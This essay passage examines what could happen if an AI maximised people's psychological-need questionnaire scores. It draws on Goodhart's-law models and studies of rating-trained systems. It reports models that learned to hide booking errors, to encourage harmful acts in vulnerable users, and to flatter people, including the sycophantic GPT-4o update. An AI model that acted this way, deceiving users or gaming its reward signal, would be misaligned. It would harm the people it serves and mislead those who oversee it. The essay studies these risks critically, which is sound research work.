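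Milton and colleagues used the three needs only to interpret respondents' answers afterwards, and they did not test anybody's skills. Some respondents may have lost less skill than they feared. One felt almost helpless without a chatbot despite knowing that they could learn things without it. If that person was right about being able to learn, they felt less competent than they were, and an AI could have corrected the error with honest reassurance.

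Existing questionnaires about dependence on AI did not capture the problem well. On average, even the young adults who called themselves dependent disagreed with the statements in them. Many of the statements come from research on addiction and concern, for example, whether the respondent could bear to lose access. The young adults used "dependent" to mean turning to AI many times a day, for almost everything, and letting it do their learning and make their decisions. The dependent group did agree with several statements more than the others did, but a researcher who looked only at the total scores could have concluded that nobody was dependent.

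*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* reports a similar failure. The survey's fixed questions did not reveal that students had given up their judgement to AI, which the researchers learned only from focus groups and students' open-ended answers. An AI that maximised scores on a fixed questionnaire might miss the most important complaint unless somebody also read what people wrote.

Some students dealt with the problem once they recognised it. More relaxed deadlines and some teaching about how to work with AI gave them a chance to learn what they were missing. They asked the AI to explain its code, had it work in small steps they could test, and changed its plans before it wrote anything. Heavy use of AI therefore need not end in a loss of skill.

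It also suggests that self-report works when people have to use their skills without help. They discover that they have lost a skill in an exam, for example, or when a colleague asks how their code works. An AI that was always available would remove most of these occasions without having to lie to anybody. A person who never has to write a paragraph alone has no reason to doubt that she could, so her competence score might recover even as her skill continued to decline.

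### From one session to a whole life

All of this evidence covers short periods. The experiments on choice and praise usually measured their effects in the same session, Luettgau and colleagues waited two to three weeks, and the software students worked on their project for a semester. Most ratings in the older experiments concerned a single task, such as a puzzle or a balancing platform, whereas the BPNSFS covers a person's current life in general. Feeling competent at puzzles for half an hour may hardly affect how capable somebody feels overall.

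Experience might also correct a false feeling before it lasts for years. A man can believe that he balances well after a stranger praises him, but he will doubt it when he keeps falling. Self-determination theorists could reasonably argue that for most people, most of the time, lasting feelings of competence require some real competence.

However, an AI would not need one intervention to last for years, because it could repeat the intervention. Suppose a compliment raises a person's competence score by 0.2 points and half of any gain fades by the next day. With a compliment every morning, the gain would eventually alternate between 0.4 points just after each compliment and 0.2 just before the next. This calculation assumes that the hundredth compliment works as well as the first, which is doubtful if people start to think that the AI praises everybody. An AI that varied its compliments, and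 kept people away from tasks that would contradict them, would have a better chance of sustaining the gain.

Nobody has tested this, and a proper test would be hard to justify. Researchers can ethically mislead a student about his balance for an afternoon if they explain the deception afterwards, but not about his abilities for twenty years.

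## Mathematical models of what happens when a measure is maximised

Nobody can run a twenty-year experiment on an AI that raises people's need scores, but researchers can model what such an AI would do under stated assumptions. Although these assumptions are always simpler than real life, the models are useful because they show which facts would determine whether the AI helps or harms people.

### Four ways in which a measure fails

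*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the processes that Goodhart's law covers into four varieties. In each, somebody cares about a goal but can observe only a metric, so they favour whatever scores well on the metric.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose an AI tries 100 ways of organising the working week and keeps the one whose participants report the highest need satisfaction. The true effects and the random errors each have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The winner will typically score about 0.7 points above the average, but only about half of this lead will be real, because the AI has selected for luck as well as quality. The winner is still better than most of the alternatives. Manheim and Garrabrant write that no inexact metric can avoid this effect, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as probably the easiest variety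 to beat, using Bayesian statistics, which here means halving the winner's apparent lead.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimisation goes beyond the range in which people observed the link between metric and goal. In an ordinary population, people who report little competence frustration may well be more skilled than average. An AI could reduce frustration further by making sure nobody attempts anything difficult, and low frustration would then no longer indicate skill. According to *Embedded Agency*, this is harder to anticipate than noise because behaviour changes sharply as a system becomes more powerful. Trials with a weak AI might therefore reveal no problem.

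*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone acts on something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, capable people tend to finish what they start, so an AI trying to make people more capable might give them tasks that anyone can finish. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models. If informative answers tend to be longer, a model trained on a learned measure of quality may write longer answers that are no better. The crudest case is changing the metric directly, as when a teacher alters pupils' grades.

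*Adversarial* Goodhart involves an agent with its own aims. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. If an AI gave money to towns where need scores rose, mayors might coach residents on how to answer. The AI itself could act like the cobra breeders if its designers rewarded it for high scores and it found a way to raise them that the designers had not considered. The language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* were too weak to manipulate their measure in this way, so the paper's results may not hold for more capable systems.

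### The cheapest way to gain two points

How much of a rise in scores is real depends partly on the resources that each way of raising them takes. Suppose a violin student scores 3 for competence and an AI is trying to raise her score to 5. It can improve her real condition by r points, for example by teaching her, or raise only her answers by m points, for example by praising her. Teaching takes 5r² units of time or another limited resource, and praise takes m², so each further point of either kind takes more than the last. An AI with limited resources will look for the combination that uses the least, because it can use the rest to raise somebody else's score.

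The AI needs r + m = 2. Its total effort is lowest when raising the score slightly further would take the same effort by either route, which happens when 10r = 2m. This gives r = 1/3 and m = 5/3, so the student is better off, but only a sixth of the gain in her score is real.

Now suppose that praise also does damage, because a student who hears that she plays beautifully practises less. Each unit of m lowers her real condition by 0.4, which also lowers her score, so a unit of m now adds only 0.6 to the score. A perfect score requires r + 0.6m = 2, and the optimal solution is r = 0.71 and m = 2.14. Her real condition changes by 0.71 − 0.4 × 2.14 = −0.14. The AI teaches her more than before, but it also praises her so much that she ends up slightly worse off than she began, despite her perfect score.

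The result depends on the costs and on the damage:

| Cost of real improvement | Cost of changing answers | Damage per unit of m | r | m | Change in real condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5r² | m² | 0 | 0.33 | 1.67 | +0.33 |
| 5r² | m² | 0.4 | 0.71 | 2.14 | −0.14 |
| 2r² | m² | 0.4 | 1.16 | 1.40 | +0.60 |
| 5r² | 4m² | 0.4 | 1.38 | 1.03 | +0.97 |
| 5r² | m² | 0.8 | 1.67 | 1.67 | +0.33 |

Cheaper teaching reverses the harm, and so does costlier deception, which designers could bring about by having examiners test the student's playing and penalise the AI for false praise. If real improvement costs a times as much as changing answers, and each unit of m does damage d, her real condition falls only when

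a × d × (1 − d) > 1

Since d(1 − d) is at most a quarter, she can end up worse off in this model only if real improvement takes more than four times as much effort as changing her answers. Very damaging praise is also less dangerous than moderately damaging praise, because harming her playing that much also lowers her score, so the AI gains little from it.

The model is rather optimistic because, with squared costs, the first small amount of teaching costs almost nothing. If teaching cost a flat 5 per point and praise a flat 1, the AI would do no teaching, and with damage of 0.4 the student's real condition would fall by 1.33. Nobody has measured these costs for need scores. The experiments with praise and trivial choices suggest that changing people's answers for an afternoon takes little effort, but keeping somebody deceived for years may take much more.

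### Errors among the highest scores

Maximising a score can harm the goal even when the two are highly correlated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a score as the goal plus an error and study what happens when only the highest-scoring options are accepted. The result depends on how often very large errors occur. If errors follow a bell curve, huge ones are so rare that the score remains informative even when selection is quite strict. If they follow a power law, huge errors are much more common, and most of the very highest scores may be due to error. Making selection stricter then improves results on the goal at first but eventually worsens them.

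For errors of the dangerous kind, they suggest that it may be counterproductive to select a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and goal. With a correlation of 0.99, this limit is the top 14%, and selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Need scales fall far short of this standard. Chen and colleagues' alpha values, from 0.64 to 0.88, imply correlations of about 0.80 to 0.94 between a subscale score and its error-free version. By the rule, an AI could safely narrow its options only to the top 75% at the lowest alpha and the top 37% at the highest. These limits account for inconsistency between statements but not for the gap between feeling capable and being capable.

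BPNSFS scores cannot exceed 5, but their errors can still be huge, because the error is the difference between the score and the goal, and a life can be terrible while its score stays at 5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang speculate that the worst errors may therefore come from how bad outcomes can get, rather than from anything unusual in the measure. They also construct a case in which the error averages zero at every value of the goal, yet maximising the score eventually makes the goal infinitely bad, because extreme errors are most common where the goal is worst.

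Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study cases in which the error depends on the goal. If the goal and the error both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising with the score, even though the correlation between them fades to zero among the top options. They call this "benign" Goodhart. In another case, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and maximising the score drives the goal to its minimum. Need scores would be closer to the second case if the people who had lost most control were also the easiest to deceive about it.

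### Objectives that leave something out

An objective can also fail because it omits something that people value, even if it measures everything it includes correctly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources and several valuable attributes, where the AI's objective includes only some of them. The AI takes resources from the omitted attributes whenever this raises its objective. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

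Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, which is the hardest of the four to measure. The designers include only the first two in the objective. Overall value rises, levels off and then falls.

The same model can describe need scores. Suppose people value feeling autonomous, competent and connected, as well as having real control over their lives, and that the total value is the sum of the four. Limited time and attention mean that the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. People start with 4 of each, a total of 16. The AI can raise the three feelings to 5.3 each without changing control, which brings the total to 19.9, close to the maximum of 20. If the AI then stops spending time on letting people run their own affairs, the three feelings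 can rise to 5.8 each, but control falls to 0 and the total drops to 17.3.

People are still better off than they were at the start, so omitting an attribute is not necessarily a disaster, but it becomes one if that attribute can get bad enough. If having no control counted as −10 instead of 0, the final total would be 7.3. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be as large as one likes under two conditions. States of the world that are too extreme in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

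They also prove that some arrangements avoid the loss. In the example, an AI that left every omitted attribute unchanged would stop at 19.9, but it would have to know what those attributes were. Alternatively, people could revise the objective regularly, each time including what they cared about most. This guarantees improvement if the AI doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. People who noticed that they were losing control could add a statement about it to the scale, but the translator whose AI secretly stopped her from refusing would not have known to add one.

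*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies AI systems trained on the judgements of people who see only part of what happens. Such a system may hide its failures, so people overrate it ("deceptive inflation"), or waste effort displaying its successes ("overjustification"). An AI trained on people's autonomy scores might hide the fact that it had overruled their decisions, or keep asking their permission for trivial things so that they notice how much choice they have.

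Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a bleaker conclusion about any fixed objective that judges only outcomes, as a need score does. An AI that acts at random does little damage, because large-scale harm takes skill. A highly capable AI can reach outcomes that its designers never imagined, and they can't list and exclude all the bad ones in advance. They prove that, under certain conditions, a safe objective must contain at least this much information about what people value:

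information ≥ D / p

p is the chance that a capable AI could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the circumstances it might face. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If D were 2.3 bits and p were one in a million, the objective would need at least 2.3 million bits, while the wording of 24 short statements contains roughly ten thousand bits.

These figures for D and p are invented, and the theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of similar outcomes, but still assume that different groups are unrelated. Human values seem more regular than this. Somebody who objects to one kind of imprisonment will probably object to most other kinds, so an AI might learn a lot from a few examples. How seriously to take the result probably depends mainly on how far such learning extends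 to unfamiliar outcomes.

### People whose judgements the AI can change

All these models treat what people value as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later exposure at +100. An AI that maximises the sum of his ratings, each based on his values at the time, will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

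A need questionnaire works in the same way, since each survey records the judgement of the person as they are by then. Suppose the violin student would average 4 for competence every year if the AI kept teaching her. If the AI instead spent a year talking her out of her ambition, she would score 2 that year and 4.5 every year afterwards, because she would no longer mind playing badly. Teaching gives the higher total over four years (16 against 15.5), but talking her out of her ambition gives the higher total over ten (42.5 against 40). Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of models, that an AI that plans far enough ahead will influence a person if doing so permanently raises their average rating above anything the AI could achieve without influence.

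Short-sighted AI systems are not reliably safer. Clickbait attracts users immediately but reduces their trust later, so an AI that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not. The same could be true of flattery if people eventually stopped believing it.

Designers could instead have the AI serve people as they were at the beginning. This can lock people into views they would otherwise have outgrown, and it doesn't always prevent unwanted change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate being one. An AI that served his original ambition would keep him writing poetry. Serving people as they are at the end is worse, because it leaves the AI free to change them in any way.

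Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find that all of them either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious. The most cautious standard includes a test they call "unambiguous desirability", which requires every version of the person that the AI could bring about to like the AI's behaviour at least as much as having it do nothing. In Bob's case, the AI can pass this test only by doing nothing.

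The mathematics cannot show which influence is wrong. If the example involved swimming lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob were afraid of water, the numbers could be the same, and most people would be glad that the AI had persisted. Telling the two cases apart requires a view about which changes in a person are legitimate, which historical accounts of autonomy also try to supply. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a complete theory of how to do so.

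A small mistake about how easily people change can have large effects. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose tastes drift towards whatever an algorithm recommends. They tested many versions of the algorithm on a model of the user whose only error was to make the user's original taste ten times too resistant to change. Satisfaction in the test correlated at 0.8 with real satisfaction, but the version with the best test result gave the user a real satisfaction of 986, while another version would have given 56,539. They don't regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that a measure can correlate at 0.8 with real satisfaction and still select a version that is far from the best.

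### When maximising a proxy stays safe

These failures are possible but not inevitable. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents on imperfect objectives in many small artificial worlds, such as grids and random networks. The true objective first rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They generated the worlds and objectives at random, so this figure does not estimate how often the same would happen with need scores. They also devised a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the fall, but it gives up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average.

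Another approach is to keep the AI close to familiar behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a proxy that correlates with the goal under some ordinary way of behaving. They prove that

real gain ≥ (score gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ

Both gains are in standard deviations, ρ is the correlation, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the AI has changed the mix of situations that occur. Suppose ρ is 0.8, scores follow a bell curve, and an AI arranges people's lives so that only their best-scoring ordinary situations still occur.

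| Situations that still occur | χ² | Gain in score | Real gain is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Best fifth | 4 | 1.40 | 0.25 |
| Best twentieth | 19 | 2.06 | −0.69 |

The theorem guarantees that moderate selection helps. Extreme selection may also help, but the theorem does not rule out harm. The guarantee does not apply if the AI creates situations that never occurred before, such as a life in which a machine secretly corrects every mistake. Using the theorem also requires knowing the correlation between need scores and the real goal, which nobody can calculate without first measuring people's actual control and skill.

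Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five simulated environments. In one, an AI that maximised average traffic speed had cars block the slip roads, which kept the motorway clear but left drivers on the slip roads waiting indefinitely. With a suitable penalty for reaching unfamiliar situations, the AI improved on ordinary behaviour in all five environments. A penalty on unusual actions was not always enough, because small changes can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an AI that gave slightly less insulin each time eventually left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. By analogy, an AI that took over one small decision a day might seem harmless on any given day but eventually control a person's life.

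*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops this approach by training an AI against the worst true goal consistent with a known correlation. Marklund and colleagues also have a more hopeful result, "Goldilocks' Law", which says that optimising some proxy to some limited degree will improve on the status quo, however little information people can give an AI about their values. The law doesn't identify the proxy or the degree, so it can't show that need scores are suitable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that designers should test a proxy under the pressures it will face in use. For need scores, this would mean trials in which an AI tries to raise them while somebody else checks people's skills and freedom.

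### The ceiling, the floor and the average

The scale's limit of 5 has the advantage that an AI gains less from extreme actions once people score near the top. But a score of 5 is like a reading from a wind gauge in a storm too strong for it to measure, an example Manheim and Garrabrant use. A person who feels fairly free and one who feels freer still can both score 5, so the AI would have no reason to help the first feel freer. The AI would also keep acting after everybody reached 5, because it could still raise the expected score by making a drop in scores less likely. For instance, it could keep the translator away from anyone who might tell her that she can't refuse.

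People can keep their competence frustration score near its minimum of 1 by attempting nothing difficult. Suppose that each hard piece the violin student masters adds 0.2 to her satisfaction score, and each one she fails adds 0.3 to her frustration score. The larger figure for failure is a guess, but Sheldon and Filak found that thwarting people's needs had a bigger effect than supporting them. If the AI gives the two scores equal weight, it will offer her a hard piece only when her chance of success is above 60%. It will therefore withhold the pieces that teach her the most if those are the ones she plays well half the time.

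A patient AI would take into account that practice makes later success more likely. But if easy pieces and praise already keep her satisfaction at 4.8, the ceiling means that years of hard practice can add at most 0.2. An AI that learns by trial and error might also never discover the benefit of practice. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors in a proxy help such a system, but that giving a bad result a mediocre score can make it stall near that result. A comfortable life without challenges could easily receive such a score.

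An average can also rise while a few people become much worse off. In a town of 1,000 people, an AI could raise 990 scores by 0.05 and cut the other ten from 5 to 1, and the average would still rise by about 0.01. Maximising the lowest score instead would protect those ten people, but it would be more exposed to noise, because the lowest of many scores is especially likely to come from somebody who misread the questions or was having a terrible day. Asking the lowest scorers again before acting would remove much of this noise with little effort.

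## AI systems and institutions that were steered by people's ratings

The cases below are only analogies for an AI that maximises need scores, because nobody in them trained a system to raise those scores. Instead, students rated their professors, and users gave AI systems a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But unlike the mathematical models of proxies, most of these cases involve real people, and in several, researchers measured both the ratings and something closer to what the ratings were meant to capture.

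### Students who rated their professors

American universities often use student ratings to decide which professors to promote. They want professors whose students learn a lot, but it is hard to check whether students learn more from highly rated professors, because able students may choose the best professors, and a lenient professor's students may get high marks without learning much.

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided both problems by using data on 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy. The Academy assigns students to professors at random. All students taking introductory calculus in the same term have the same syllabus and exam, and each professor marks one exam question for all the students. The students must then take more advanced courses in mathematics and engineering, however badly they did in calculus.

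Carrell and West estimated each calculus professor's effect on students' results in calculus and in the same students' later courses. They compared these estimates with students' ratings of the professor's "effectiveness in facilitating my learning". Professors' ranking by ratings correlated at 0.36 with their ranking by effect on calculus results, but at −0.31 with their ranking by effect on later results. The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

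The ratings contained information about teaching, since students could to some extent recognise the professors who helped them do well in calculus. But students could not know how well prepared they were for courses they had not yet taken. Carrell and West suggest that some professors, who had seen the exam in advance, taught to it, while others gave students a deeper understanding, though they admit this is speculation.

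A competence scale might have had the same fault. A student who has done well in calculus has good reason to feel capable at it. She might therefore honestly report feeling more competent after being taught by the professor who prepared her less well for engineering, even if nobody had deceived her or inflated her marks.

Choosing professors by their ratings would do little harm for any one course. A professor who was one standard deviation better at preparing students for later courses raised their results in those courses by only 0.05 standard deviations. On a rough calculation, choosing a professor rated one standard deviation higher would lower later results by about 0.016 standard deviations (0.31 × 0.05). The negative correlation may also be specific to calculus. Summarising all the subjects they studied, Carrell and West make the weaker claim that ratings are poor predictors of later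 results.

The Academy is also unusual because its students must take the later courses. Carrell and West cite a study by Hoffmann and Oreopoulos in which a professor's ratings affected whether students dropped the course and whether they took more in the subject. At an ordinary university, a popular professor might do good by keeping students interested in mathematics, a benefit that would not appear in the Academy's data.

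### Training an AI on users' approval

AI developers can use people's ratings directly to train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, each reply receives a numerical reward, and training makes replies like the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come partly or wholly from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, a user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another scenario, the model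 acted as a therapist. Users told it they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and it learned to encourage them.

The model had already been through safety training and rarely behaved like this at the start, but a few rounds of training on feedback were enough to change that. Its designers would have wanted it to handle bookings honestly and give sound advice, but its ratings rose as it did less of both.

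Most people would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore ran versions of the therapy scenario in which only some users rewarded this, in one case 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from hints in their background that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and it encouraged them to take drugs while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the 2% case, an auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no vulnerable users.

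Adding ordinary safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, although it improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows how training responds to such users, not how common they are. They also acknowledge that some of the scenarios are unrealistic. The booking scenario is harder to dismiss because it could arise with any users who cannot see what the AI has done, gullible or not. If an AI arranged people's lives, they would often be in this position.

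### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

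The GPT-4o update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. Users' feedback probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. In its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

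Ratings also influenced the decision to release the model. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

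OpenAI gives no figures for how much the ratings rose or how much more flattering the model became, so the size of the gap is unknown. The case is still good evidence that approval ratings can mislead experienced developers, because OpenAI was explaining its own mistake and had little reason to exaggerate it.

OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, and notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Negative ratings are therefore a good way to find problems, but minimising them is less safe, since the simulated booking assistant avoided negative feedback by hiding its errors.

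### Flattery and judgement

People often ask for advice about a quarrel to get an outside view, and an AI that takes their side may please them without giving them one. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

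In their most realistic experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 Americans to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. The AI endorsed the actions of half of them and disapproved of the actions of the other half. The people whose actions it endorsed became 1.04 points more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they were in the right, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the AI's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

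Nobody knows who was to blame in these conflicts. Because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, both groups should have been about equally at fault, so at least one misjudged its own behaviour, and it may have been the one whose AI disapproved. The experiments with invented conflicts are clearer because participants imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Flattery made them 43% to 62% more convinced that they were right and 21% to 28% less willing to make amends, and they too preferred the flattering replies.

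The "dependence" in the paper's title means that participants said they intended to return to the AI. Cheng and colleagues did not observe whether they did, and returning to an adviser is not a problem in itself. But some participants described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair", which suggests they thought they had received an outside view. If so, they rated the AI highly partly for an outside view it had not given them.

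### Three weeks of flattery

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer, assigning 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The suggested topics involved potentially unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the study was designed to detect any harm from flattery.

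After each session, users of the flattering AI felt better and more understood than users of the neutral one, and found the conversation more helpful. Yet over the three weeks they reported less satisfaction with their social interactions in real life, 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70. They spent about as much time with other people as before, so the difference seems to lie in how they experienced that time. Users of the neutral AI felt 0.56 points less understood by the AI than by the people in their lives, compared with 0.13 points for users of the flattering AI. Ibrahim and colleagues believe that people seemed less satisfying when an AI could make users feel almost as understood with so little effort on their part.

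The difference in social satisfaction is small, and social satisfaction was a preregistered exploratory outcome rather than one of the study's main tests. One of the main tests, how understood participants felt by other people, showed no clear difference, and the two groups did not differ in general mood. The result is therefore tentative, but nothing in the session ratings indicated it.

When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three kinds of AI without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. These people tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best, and they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In a separate experiment, people rated a flattering AI well above a neutral one for emotional support but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. People can apparently distinguish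 comfort from information when asked specific enough questions, but a single rating of a conversation combines the two.

### An AI that seeks a relationship

Hannah Kirk, who led the paper on social reward hacking, also tested how people's ratings of an AI change over a month. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal calculations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The warmest versions expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest were formal and distant. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

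After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People had grown tired of the relationship-seeking versions and gradually come to like the others more than they had at first. A developer who relied on the first ratings would have overestimated the lasting advantage almost threefold.

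Over the month, users of relationship-seeking versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment. This sadness grew faster for them than for other users, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Over the same period, they came to feel less understood by the AI. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "liking" something and "wanting" it, which also occurs in addiction. They found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health from four weeks of use.

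Some sadness at the end of a daily habit is normal, and 6 points out of 100 is far from addiction. But an AI company that judged its product by how much people wanted to return could have counted the growing attachment as a success, even as the conversations became less enjoyable.

This trial is also some of the best evidence that ratings can be accurate. People found the relationship-seeking versions more likeable but no more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points), and this changed little over the month. Charm alone did not make them overrate the AI's usefulness. Agreement may affect ratings more, since users of the flattering AI in the three-week trial did find it more helpful.

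People liked the moderately relationship-seeking versions best and the warmest version less. An AI trained on ratings would therefore not keep getting warmer. But attachment also peaked at moderate warmth, so the versions people liked best were among those they became most attached to.

### Conversations that could disempower people

The trials used AI systems that researchers had deliberately made flattering or warm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at ordinary use. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading users' messages themselves.

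Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. This definition resembles autonomy in self-determination theory but adds a condition that beliefs be true, which questionnaires about psychological needs can't check. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered.

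A transcript rarely shows whether a user has acted against her values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, an AI might confirm a user's belief that the government is stalking him, call a user's partner "toxic", or write every message a user sends to someone she is dating. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

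Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This was true whether the potential was for distorted beliefs, delegated value judgements or delegated actions.

The pattern changed when the transcript contained signs that harm had actually occurred. The share of thumbs-up was still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their own values or judged by values that weren't theirs. Some people, for instance, sent a message the AI had written for them and came back to complain that "it wasn't me".

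This is probably because the signs of harm differ. Sharma and colleagues usually recognised a misguided action by the user's regret, and people who regret following advice naturally rate it badly. A person with a false belief doesn't know it is false, just as the translator didn't know she could no longer refuse the AI's plans. These ratings from real users are evidence that people rate an AI lower when they notice harm and may rate it higher when they don't notice the harm.

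This evidence is limited because people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Users may also have liked the conversations for other reasons, such as sympathy during a crisis. Delegating a decision can be sensible, and Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. The automatic classification was also imperfect, although it came within one level of a human rater's judgement on a four-level scale in more than 95% of cases.

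Developers can also do better than using raw thumbs-up. Many train a preference model to predict which replies people would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each and used the preference model to pick the best. Choosing from more replies didn't make the chosen ones much more or less disempowering. The preference model therefore didn't favour such replies as much as users' ratings might suggest, but it didn't meaningfully reduce them either.

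### Whether a need scale would have done better

A need scale improves on a thumbs-up by measuring frustration as well as satisfaction. It also covers a person's life, so it can register what happens after a conversation ends. If an AI lies to a man about a booking, he may give it a thumbs-up and then find at the airport that he has no ticket. His need scores may fall even if he blames the airline, because none of the questions are about who was responsible. Training an AI on those scores would give it a reason not to lie to him that training on thumbs-up would not.

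Nobody gave need scales to the people in these studies, so the last column of the table is guesswork.

| Person | Rating at the time | Need scores later |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller who wrongly believes he has a booking | Good | Lower once he finds out |
| User who regrets sending a message the AI wrote | Often bad | Lower autonomy, and lower relatedness if it damaged a relationship |
| Student whose professor taught to the exam | Good | Higher competence at first, perhaps lower in later courses |
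| User of a flattering AI for three weeks | Good | Slightly lower relatedness, if any change |
| User who adopts a conspiracy theory | Often good | Unclear, because he may feel capable and independent but quarrel with his family |

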